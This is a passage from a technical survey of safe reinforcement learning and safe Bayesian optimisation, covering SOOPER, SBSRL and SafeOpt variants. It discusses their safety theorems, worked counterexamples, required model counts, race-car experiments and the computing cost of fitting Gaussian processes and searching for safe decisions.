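| 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 | Learner |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5.4 | Fallback |

The handover at step 3 stays within the limit because the total of 4.0 checked at step 2 already included any cost the fallback policy might incur from that point on. If data from later episodes halve the charge at step 3, the total there falls to 4.45 and the learner may act. In this way the range of permitted behaviour grows without an explicit list of safe policies.

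Unlike GoSafeOpt, SOOPER can enforce a limit on total cost, because it keeps a running total.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode is within the budget. It assumes a calibrated model and a fallback policy that meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start. The argument just given applies when the dynamics are noise-free, but with noise the rule can exceed the budget on average.

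Suppose the budget is 5 and the learner's first action costs 0. The action leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the fallback policy will cost 0, or a bad state, from which it will cost 9.8. The average is 4.9, so the rule permits the action. In the bad state, the fallback policy takes over and the run costs 9.8. In the good state, the cost so far is 0, so the rule lets the learner take a second action, which costs 4.9. The average over both cases is then 7.35.

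The rule lets the learner use up the savings from lucky runs, which should have offset the high cost of unlucky ones. The published proof averages the cost of a handover over all possible next states, but the handover happens only in the bad ones. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as negligible noise, or a stricter rule that reserves these savings. The proof also requires the fallback policy to keep control until the end of the episode, whereas the printed rule makes a new decision at every step.

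### A planning problem that ends at the handover

SOOPER trains its policy on simulated runs in the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from that state onwards.

Suppose the fallback policy would earn 20 from the current state. A shortcut between two obstacles would earn 50, but the rule would immediately block it and hand control to the fallback policy, so in the simulation the shortcut is worth only 20. A wider route earns 35 and never triggers a handover, so the learner takes it. Once the model's uncertainty about the shortcut is low enough, the rule stops blocking it and its simulated value rises to 50.

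The planning problem has no cost constraint, so standard deep reinforcement learning methods can solve it. On a cart-pole task and a simulated race car, Wendl and colleagues tested a version whose simulated runs did not end at the handover. This version continued to incur high costs because its training gave it no information about when the fallback policy would take over in real runs.

The planner also adds a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. The resulting data improve the model's predictions and reduce the charge that causes handovers. SOOPER therefore doesn't need ActSafe's separate exploration phase, during which performance can be arbitrarily poor.

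### What the regret bound covers

SOOPER's second theorem limits the reward lost over the whole of learning. After N episodes, the total shortfall compared with the best safe policy is at most of order

γ^(7/2) · √N

where γ is the information gain from about N log N observations. The shortfall has two sources. The rule would sometimes interrupt even the best policy, because the model is not yet certain that it is safe, and the learner also plans with an imperfect model. Both losses shrink as the model improves.

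The average loss per episode tends to zero only if γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Even in a very favourable case, where γ equals ln N and every constant is 1, the bound on this average rises for the first 1,100 episodes and falls below 1 only after about 2 billion.

The constants in the bound can be enormous. The proof needs a fallback policy whose actions are random enough that it occasionally does what the best policy would do, and one factor in the bound measures how rarely this happens. For two control signals that each range from −1 to 1, this factor is at least 3.5 million if the fallback policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and more than 10¹⁷¹ if the standard deviation is 0.1. The bound also grows without limit as the best policy's cost approaches the budget, so Wendl and colleagues assume that this cost stays strictly below the budget.

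The fallback policy limits which policies SOOPER can find, much as the return condition does in SafeMDP. SOOPER can adopt a policy only if it could switch to the fallback policy at any moment without exceeding the budget. The theorem assumes that the fallback policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state, which ensures that the best policy qualifies. If this assumption is false, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that qualify.

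### Safety under every sampled model

SBSRL certifies the whole policy before the episode begins by simulating it in M models, so it does not need a fallback policy to monitor each run. Each model is a random function from the Gaussian process prior and describes one complete version of the dynamics.

The scenario bounds of Tokmak and colleagues also use random functions, but assume that the true function comes from the same distribution. SBSRL treats the true dynamics as one fixed function whose RKHS norm, measured from the prior mean, is at most B. It draws M models, enough to make it likely that at least one is close to the true dynamics at every input. A policy that is safe under all M models is then safe under that one, and so nearly safe under the true dynamics. The theorem about the number of models comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process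 Dynamics* (2025), which applies the same idea to planning sequences of control inputs.

As data arrive, SBSRL truncates the models by moving any prediction outside the current confidence bounds to the nearest bound. Suppose a model predicts a next position of 7, the bounds are 4 and 6, and the true value is 5.5. Truncation changes the prediction to 6 and reduces its error from 1.5 to 0.5. If the bounds are correct, truncation never moves a prediction further from the true value, so a model that was close at the start remains close.

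Even the closest model has some error, so SBSRL tightens the budget. Let ζ be the largest error of that model in any state variable. For episodes of T steps, a policy qualifies only if its expected cost under each of the M models is at most C − Δ, where

Δ = ζ·√d·T²·c_max/σ

and c_max is the highest possible cost of a step. This is the most that an error of ζ in each state variable can change the expected cost of an episode. Δ must also be smaller than the margin by which some initial policy meets the budget under all the models allowed at the start. Otherwise SBSRL might have no policy to begin with.

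### Exploration as a minimum requirement

SBSRL chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two constraints. The policy must meet the tightened budget, and its expected total model uncertainty along the run, calculated with the mean model, must reach a threshold. Vignola and colleagues prefer this uncertainty constraint to a bonus because a bonus needs careful tuning and may send the learner into irrelevant regions.

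Suppose one safe policy has a predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and a total uncertainty of 2. If the learner maximises reward plus twice the uncertainty, it chooses the second policy, which scores 12 against 11. If it instead maximises reward subject to an uncertainty of at least 0.4, both policies are informative enough and it chooses the first. The constraint changes the choice only when the safe policy with the highest predicted reward has an uncertainty below the threshold.

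When no safe policy reaches the threshold, learning stops, and SBSRL returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. The theorem sets the threshold at

ε·σ / (2·G·T·β)

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and G is the larger of the highest cost and the highest reward of a step. For ε = 1, σ = 0.1, G = 1, T = 100 and β = 3, the threshold is about 0.00017. Learning would have to continue until no safe policy had more than that much uncertainty in total over 100 steps.

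With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget, and learning stops after a finite number of episodes, which grows with γ³/ε². The final policy is then within ε of the best policy reachable from the initial safe ones along a continuous path of policies whose expected costs all stay more than ε + Δ below the budget. SBSRL may therefore miss a better policy in a separate safe region, just as SafeOpt cannot cross a dip. Unlike SOOPER's regret bound, this result does not limit the reward lost during learning.

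### How many models the proof requires

A single random model has an error of at most ζ in all d state variables, at every input, with probability at least

p = exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ))

The small-ball exponent φ describes how hard it is for a random function to stay near zero. The probability that one remains within ζ of zero everywhere is e^(−φ). The probability that none of the M models is close enough is at most (1 − p)^M, so to keep it below δ the proof requires

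M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.01, one state variable needs about 680 models. The count grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

| State variables | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 680 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 2.2 billion |
| 7 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

Choosing a larger B to be cautious also increases the requirement. For a single state variable, doubling B from 2 to 4 raises it from 680 to about 276,000.

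The required accuracy adds to the difficulty. With T = 100, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the tightening Δ is 200,000 times ζ. To keep Δ at or below 1, at least one model must match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 at every input.

An exponent of 3 is far too low for such a small ζ. A random function that stays within 0.000005 of zero everywhere must also do so at any given input. If its prior standard deviation at that input is 1, the probability of it being that close to zero there is about 0.000004, so φ is at least 12.4. The formula then requires more than 10²⁵ models for four state variables. A larger ζ needs fewer models, but the tightening may then use up the whole budget.

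Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case number can be large, but report that far fewer models were enough in practice. They used 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. With the example's values, 30 models guarantee only an 18% chance that one is close enough, even for a single state variable.

They also suggest choosing the number of models to suit the available computing power and then adjusting the tightening. The formula leaves little freedom to do this, because with B = 2 and δ = 0.01 it requires at least 32 models for one state variable, however large ζ is.

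### Tests with Gaussian processes

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, using five random seeds for each. It stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the constraint only under the mean model exceeded the limit in both tasks. This is good evidence that checking several models helps, although the 30 used here are fewer than the proof requires.

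On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes on exploration alone. The team set SBSRL's exploration threshold by hand and kept it fixed. If the threshold was too high, no safe policy could reach it and SBSRL soon stopped exploring, while a threshold that was too low slowed learning. The constraint therefore also needs some tuning, although in theory a poor threshold does not affect safety.

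These main tests also used a simpler sampling method than the theorem requires. Instead of keeping 30 complete functions, the program drew a new prediction error at every step. These independent errors partly cancel out. If the system neither amplifies nor reduces deviations, a constant error of 0.01 adds up to 0.2 over 20 steps, while independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a total with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The simpler method can therefore understate the effect of a systematic error in the model.

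The team compared the shortcut, which draws errors step by step, with two methods that draw complete functions. On the pendulum, the final rewards were −185 for step-by-step errors, −190 for functions drawn from the prior, as in the theorem, and −196 for functions redrawn after every episode. All three scored about −275 on the cart-pole. Only the redrawn functions led to violations, which were small. The shortcut did no visible harm on these two tasks, but both systems have few state variables.

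### Neural networks in simulation

For larger problems, both teams replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. SOOPER's safety theorem applies in principle to any calibrated model, but ensembles may not be calibrated. SBSRL's proof requires one model that is close to the truth everywhere, and an ensemble of five is not guaranteed to contain one. Vignola and colleagues call their version an "empirical heuristic" that the theorems do not cover. Both algorithms also use neural networks to estimate future costs, which is another source of error.

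Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained a cautious policy in a version of each task with altered physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning in the correct version. In each task they used five seeds and averaged the costs over 128 runs.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five tasks. In each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that also stayed within the budget. The other algorithms were CRPO and a primal-dual method, which are both standard for constrained problems, and SAILR, which also uses a backup policy. All of them started from the same cautious policy.

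SOOPER also remained safe when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the cautious policies had not encountered such disturbances in training. The theorem assumes additive Gaussian noise, so it does not cover this test. The result suggests that a sufficiently conservative fallback policy can compensate for some errors in the model.

A good fallback policy can also speed up learning. In one navigation task, the team halved the size of the goal and used a fallback policy trained on the original size. SOOPER learned faster than SAILR, whose fallback policy only braked. Two learners that had to start their main policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

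Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with SOOPER and with MBPO, a model-based method without a safety rule. They first trained on existing data with five seeds, then continued training from each result with five more, giving 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode on all five tasks and earned more reward than the safe alternatives. MBPO exceeded the budget on some tasks.

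The comparison is stronger for using several starting points, because safety during early learning depends heavily on the initial model. The team also varied the ensemble size on the cart-pole task. Five networks were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

### Trials on a real race car

Both teams also trained a small remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements.

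| | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Cautious policy from a simulator | Models trained on 25,000 real steps |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 |
| Comparison | CRPO | SBSRL using only the mean cost estimate |
| Mean cost | Within the budget throughout | Within the budget of 15 throughout |
| Final reward | About twice the starting policy's | Higher than the starting policy's |

On their project page, Wendl and colleagues describe the comparison method in their trial as unsafe. They also repeated the trial with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 real steps, roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the fallback policy while its mean cost stayed within the budget. The SBSRL variant that used only the mean estimate had higher costs during training than the full algorithm.

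The cost in these trials depends mainly on the car's kinetic energy when it hits an obstacle. Vignola and colleagues chose a budget that permits light contact with the tyres but penalises hard collisions. This is reasonable for a small car and soft obstacles, but a car that stays within the budget may still have collided with something.

Both teams report means over a few seeds, which can hide a single bad run. SBSRL's three seeds of 75 episodes each total 225 real episodes. Even if none of them had included a hard collision, the true hard-collision rate could be as high as 1.3% per episode at 95% confidence, assuming a constant rate.

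## What the safety guarantee costs in computation

The theorems about safe exploration count trials, moves or episodes, but not the computing time between them. That time goes into fitting the model, finding the decisions it certifies as safe, choosing one of them and, when actions have lasting effects, planning ahead.

In safe Bayesian optimisation, the first three tasks recur after every trial, because each reading changes the confidence bounds. Model-based reinforcement learning can usually wait until an episode ends to fit its model, but a safety filter or a predictive controller has to plan at every control step. Some work can be done before the first trial, such as choosing the kernel, setting B or L, or training a network on simulated data.

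### Fitting a Gaussian process

The formulas for a Gaussian process contain the inverse of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of readings. The standard method takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, so ten times as many readings take a thousand times as long. On a computer that performs 100 billion operations per second, one fit to 1,000 readings takes about 3 milliseconds, and the matrix occupies 8 megabytes. With 100,000 readings, one fit takes about 55 minutes, and the matrix occupies 80 gigabytes.

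A tuning task with 100 trials stays far below this limit, but a robot that records every transition soon approaches it. The race car in the previous section receives 60 commands a second, so it would produce 100,000 transitions in 28 minutes. A matrix for the 5 million steps of ActSafe's camera experiments would need 200 terabytes.

If the kernel is fixed, the program can extend its previous calculation when a new reading arrives, which takes only about n² operations for n readings. If it re-estimates the length scales after every trial, it has to repeat the full calculation for each value it tries. Fixing the kernel therefore takes much less computation, but the user has to choose it correctly in advance.

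Extra constraints need not add much computation. The variance formula does not contain the readings, so constraints with the same kernel, noise level and trial points have the same variance and differ only in their means. The accelerator's 224 limits could share most of their computation in this way.

### Why grids fail beyond a few parameters

SafeOpt checks every decision on a finite list, usually a grid when the parameters are continuous. With 25 values per parameter, two parameters give 625 decisions and six give about 244 million. After n measurements, calculating the confidence bounds takes about n² operations per decision.

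The search for expanders is much slower. The version that uses imaginary readings may have to compare every certified decision with every uncertified one, at about n operations per pair. The table assumes 100 readings, a grid with half its decisions certified, and the same computer as before.

| Parameters | Decisions on the grid | Time for all confidence bounds | Time for all expander checks |
|---|---|---|---|
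| 2 | 625 | 0.06 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.04 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 6 | 244 million | 24 seconds | 172 days |

These times are for choosing a single trial. A program can save work by checking the decisions with the widest intervals first and stopping at the first expander, but this doesn't help when no expanders remain.

In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) measured computation time while tuning four controller gains on a high-precision positioning stage. Each trial took 1.2 seconds. SafeOpt on a grid initially needed about 10 seconds to choose a trial. After 50 trials it needed 20 minutes, a thousand times as long as the trial, and the team stopped the run. Most of this time went into searching for expanders.

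| Method | Trials | Total time | Position error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50, then stopped | 253 minutes | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 minutes | 23.3 |
| GoOSE with a particle swarm | 100 | 18 minutes | 31.7 |
| Manufacturer's automatic tuner | Not given | 2 minutes | 52.6 |

The paper describes the version without a grid as seven times faster, but this compares its time for 100 trials with the grid version's time for 50. Per trial, it was nearly 14 times faster. It was slower than GoOSE because it still searched for expanders, and the paper attributes its smaller final error to this wider exploration.

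### Searching without a grid

In the grid-free version, Zagorowska and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with a series of optimisation problems, which they solve with pattern search. Pattern search tests a few points around the current one and moves to a better point if it finds one. Otherwise it halves the spacing and tries again, until the spacing is very small. The program runs the slow expander calculation only at the points the search visits.

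Pattern search is local, so it may miss an expander elsewhere. In a simulation with three gains, the team drew sample points across the search space to find a starting point for the expander search. The final safe set covered 31% of the space with 100 sample points but only 0.3% with 700, because the search then started very close to the seeds. Both runs found the same controller, so an engineer who wanted only a good controller would not have noticed the difference. However, active learning over the whole safe region would have missed most of that region with 700 points.

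Missing an expander loses a chance to enlarge the safe set but does not make a trial unsafe. The solver's numerical tolerance could make a trial unsafe, because the solver may accept a point that slightly violates its constraints. The tolerance in these simulations was 0.01, so it would be prudent to recalculate the safety bound at the chosen decision before running the trial.

A particle swarm moves many candidate decisions through the search space at once, drawing each one towards the best points found so far. This also avoids the grid, but Zagorowska and colleagues point out that it is a heuristic. The earlier swarm version of SafeOpt needed a different rule for choosing trials, and further adjustments to work well.

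Searching along lines reduces the problem to one dimension at a time. In 2019, Kirschner and colleagues applied this idea to safe Bayesian optimisation and used it to tune the Swiss Free Electron Laser with up to 40 parameters. Searching a line of 1,000 points takes the same amount of computation with twenty parameters as with two. With 100 readings and half the line certified, checking every pair for expanders takes about 0.25 milliseconds on the computer assumed above. Each trial can still meet the same safety condition, but the search covers only one slice of the safe set at a time. It may need many changes of direction to get around an unsafe region or follow a narrow diagonal ridge. SafeOpt's theorem about certifying everything reachable also no longer applies.

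LoS-GP-UCB uses neither the grid nor the expanders. Under its safety rule, taken from LoSBO, each reading certifies a ball around the decision tried. The safe set is a union of these balls, at most one for each seed or trial. Within each ball, the algorithm starts several local searches for the decision with the highest upper bound on f. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. With 100 balls, five searches per ball and 50 points per search, it evaluates 25,000 points, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds with 100 readings.

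As with LoSBO, a poor search cannot make a trial unsafe. But LoS-GP-UCB has no expanders, so like Safe-UCB it may find only a modest reward. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* argues that this may not be a serious problem in practice. It also considers choosing the most uncertain certified decision, which is closer to SafeOpt, but reports that choosing the highest upper bound worked slightly better.

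The number of trials needed grows steeply with the number of parameters, as it does in policy search, and faster search does not reduce it. LoS-GP-UCB can choose a trial quickly in ten dimensions, but each trial still certifies only a tiny part of the space as safe.

### Cheaper models

A sparse Gaussian process summarises the n readings with m artificial ones, called inducing points. Fitting then takes about n·m² operations instead of n³. For 100,000 readings and 500 inducing points, the main matrix shrinks from 80 gigabytes to 400 megabytes, and one pass of the fit takes about a quarter of a second.

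The summary may smooth out a narrow dip in q and so make an unsafe decision look safe. The formulas for β in the earlier section apply to the exact posterior, so a valid safety bound would also have to account for the approximation error.

Sparse models don't necessarily save time on small problems. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, compared several models in active learning without a safety rule. Choosing 20 trials took under 50 seconds with an ordinary Gaussian process and under 120 seconds with a sparse one that had 15 inducing points. The sparse model needed more training iterations, and with so few readings each iteration was hardly any faster.

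A linear model needs even less computation. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that Gaussian processes with linear kernels matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions, once a geometric transformation stopped the search from running to the boundary. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of readings, and the team used over 20,000 readings to optimise molecules.

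These tests had no safety constraints, and the result may not hold for problems that do. An optimiser can benefit from a crude model that points in roughly the right direction, because a bad guess wastes only one trial, but a safety certificate requires a valid bound for every decision it allows. If the constraint really is linear, the method of Amani and colleagues can provide such a bound, but in 6,000 dimensions it would need about 6,000 safe seeds.

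Neural ensembles suit the largest data sets because one pass through the training data takes time proportional to its size, and prediction time doesn't depend on that size. But using them means giving up the safety guarantee, as explained earlier.

### Planning at 60 steps a second

A controller that runs at 60 Hz has 16.7 milliseconds per step, enough for about 1.7 billion operations on the assumed computer. If it compares 1,000 plans of 20 steps each, it has to make 20,000 predictions and has about 83,000 operations for each one. Predicting a variance from n readings with a Gaussian process takes about n² operations, so the controller can use at most about 290 readings, which the race car would collect in five seconds.

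Five small neural networks with 8,000 weights each would just fit into the same time, however much data they had been trained on. A graphics processor would raise both limits, but the Gaussian process would still slow down as data accumulated.

Checking each plan under several models multiplies the computation. SBSRL's proof can require billions of models, but SBSRL checks its policy before the episode starts, so the checks do not have to fit into a control step. During a real run, SOOPER only has to calculate the policy's next action and the estimated cost of switching to the fallback policy, both of which neural networks can do quickly.

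### Training a network to choose safe experiments

Amortisation means doing a large computation once in advance so that each later use takes little computation. Safe active learning normally refits models of f and q after every trial, then searches for the most informative certified decision. Li and colleagues amortise this work by training a neural network to choose the next decision directly from the readings so far and the number of trials left.

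The network trains only on artificial problems. For each one, the program draws random functions f and q from Gaussian processes with varied length scales and noise levels. It builds each function from 100 cosine waves, so evaluating it at any point takes little computation. The mean of q is positive at the centre of the domain and can fall below zero towards the edges, so the simulated runs start from readings near the centre, as an engineer might.

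The network then chooses a series of trials, and the program scores the whole series:

[−log p(readings of f) − sum of log max(γ, probability that each trial is unsafe)] / number of readings

Here p is the probability density of the new readings given the initial ones. The first term is large when the readings are hard to predict from one another, and therefore informative. The second term lowers the score for risky trials. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the average score over many artificial problems.

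The team set γ to 0.05, so reducing a trial's risk below 5% brings no further benefit. Above 5%, the network can trade risk for information. Doubling the risk from 5% to 10% lowers the sum in brackets by log 2, and doubling the standard deviation of the predicted reading raises it by the same amount on average. With a 5% limit, the method of Schreiter et al. would reject a trial with a 10% risk however informative it was.

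Li and colleagues tested the network on five problems, with five runs each. Two were artificial functions with two inputs, and two used measurements from a rocket booster and an engine. The fifth was Zimmer and colleagues' simulated fuel system, which has seven inputs.

- **Speed:** The network chose trials 10 to 600 times faster than the other methods. On the fuel system it took less than 0.1 seconds per trial, while a Gaussian process method that is usually fast took about 8.4 seconds.
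- **Accuracy:** The final models were about as accurate as those from ordinary safe active learning, but slightly worse on one artificial function and on the fuel system. They were better than models from randomly chosen certified trials on all five problems.
- **Safety:** More than 95% of the trials were safe on every problem. For a run of 100 trials, a rate of 95% would mean five unsafe ones.

Training on one computer with a consumer graphics card took about 2.5 hours for two inputs, 4 hours for three and 12 hours for seven. For the fuel system, the time saved equals the training time after about 45 runs (nine tasks of five runs each). If the machine cannot wait 8 seconds between trials, the slower method is unusable and this comparison doesn't matter.

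The method has no theoretical safety guarantee. Li and colleagues argue that the usual guarantees depend on well-chosen kernel settings, which users rarely have. The violations described earlier for SafeOpt with β = 2 support this criticism. But the network depends on similar assumptions, because it learned from functions drawn with particular length scales. For the fuel system, the team centred these length scales on plausible values. If the real system behaves differently from the training functions, the user has no explicit bound to widen.

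Giving up the guarantee also saves very little time. With 110 readings and a fixed kernel, fitting a Gaussian process and checking one proposed decision take about 5 microseconds on the assumed computer. The slow parts of the conventional method are re-estimating the kernel settings and searching through a million possible trials.

A user could therefore let the network propose a trial and have a Gaussian process with a valid β check it, as GoOSE does with proposals from its oracle. If the proposal failed, the program could move it towards a known safe decision until it passed. This combination would restore the safety guarantee under the usual assumptions, but it would not guarantee that the program explores everything reachable. Li and colleagues did not test it, and frequent rejections might make the trials less informative.

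### When the expense is worth paying

The table compares the model classes and the main ways of searching them. For the sparse model, m is the number of inducing points.

| Model or method | Computing cost for n readings | Safety guarantee | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process on a grid | n³ to fit, n² per grid point, plus the expander search | Yes, with a correct kernel and a valid β | Four controller gains, stopped after 50 trials |
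| Exact Gaussian process without a full grid | n³ to fit, n² per point visited | Same for safety, weaker for exploration | Free-electron laser with up to 40 parameters |
| LoS-GP-UCB | n³ to fit, n² per point visited | Yes, with a correct Lipschitz constant and noise limit | Ten dimensions, artificial functions |
| Sparse Gaussian process | n·m² to fit, m² per point | Only if the bounds cover the approximation error | Fuel system with seven inputs |
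| Linear kernel | Proportional to n | Only for a linear constraint with enough seeds | 6,000 dimensions, without safety constraints |
| Neural ensemble | Proportional to n per training pass, fixed per prediction | Generally none | Camera images, 5 million simulated steps |
| Amortised safe active learning | Hours of training, then about n² per trial | None | Fuel system with seven inputs |

The guarantees in the table depend on conditions that the largest tests did not always meet. For example, the positioning stage used a constant β of 3.

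Whether the computation is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm an unsafe trial does. Suppose an ordinary optimiser crashes a machine in 5% of its trials and each crash stops work for a day. A run of 100 trials then loses five days on average. Even at 20 minutes per trial, safe optimisation would need only 33 hours of computing. In a simulator that restarts in one second, the same crashes waste five seconds, so an ordinary optimiser is the better choice. Simulated crashes can also be useful, because they show where the unsafe region begins.

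The importance of computing time also depends on the time between trials. The study with the tetraplegic patient ran 564 trials over ten weeks, or about eight a day, so a few minutes of computing per trial would hardly have mattered. On the positioning stage, 100 trials took two minutes of machine time, and almost all of the rest went into computation. A fast search method is valuable there even if it misses some expanders.

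Amortised active learning suits machines that can run a trial every second or so and engineers who test many similar systems. Its reported time of under 0.1 seconds may still be too slow for a 60 Hz controller, which allows about 0.017 seconds per step.
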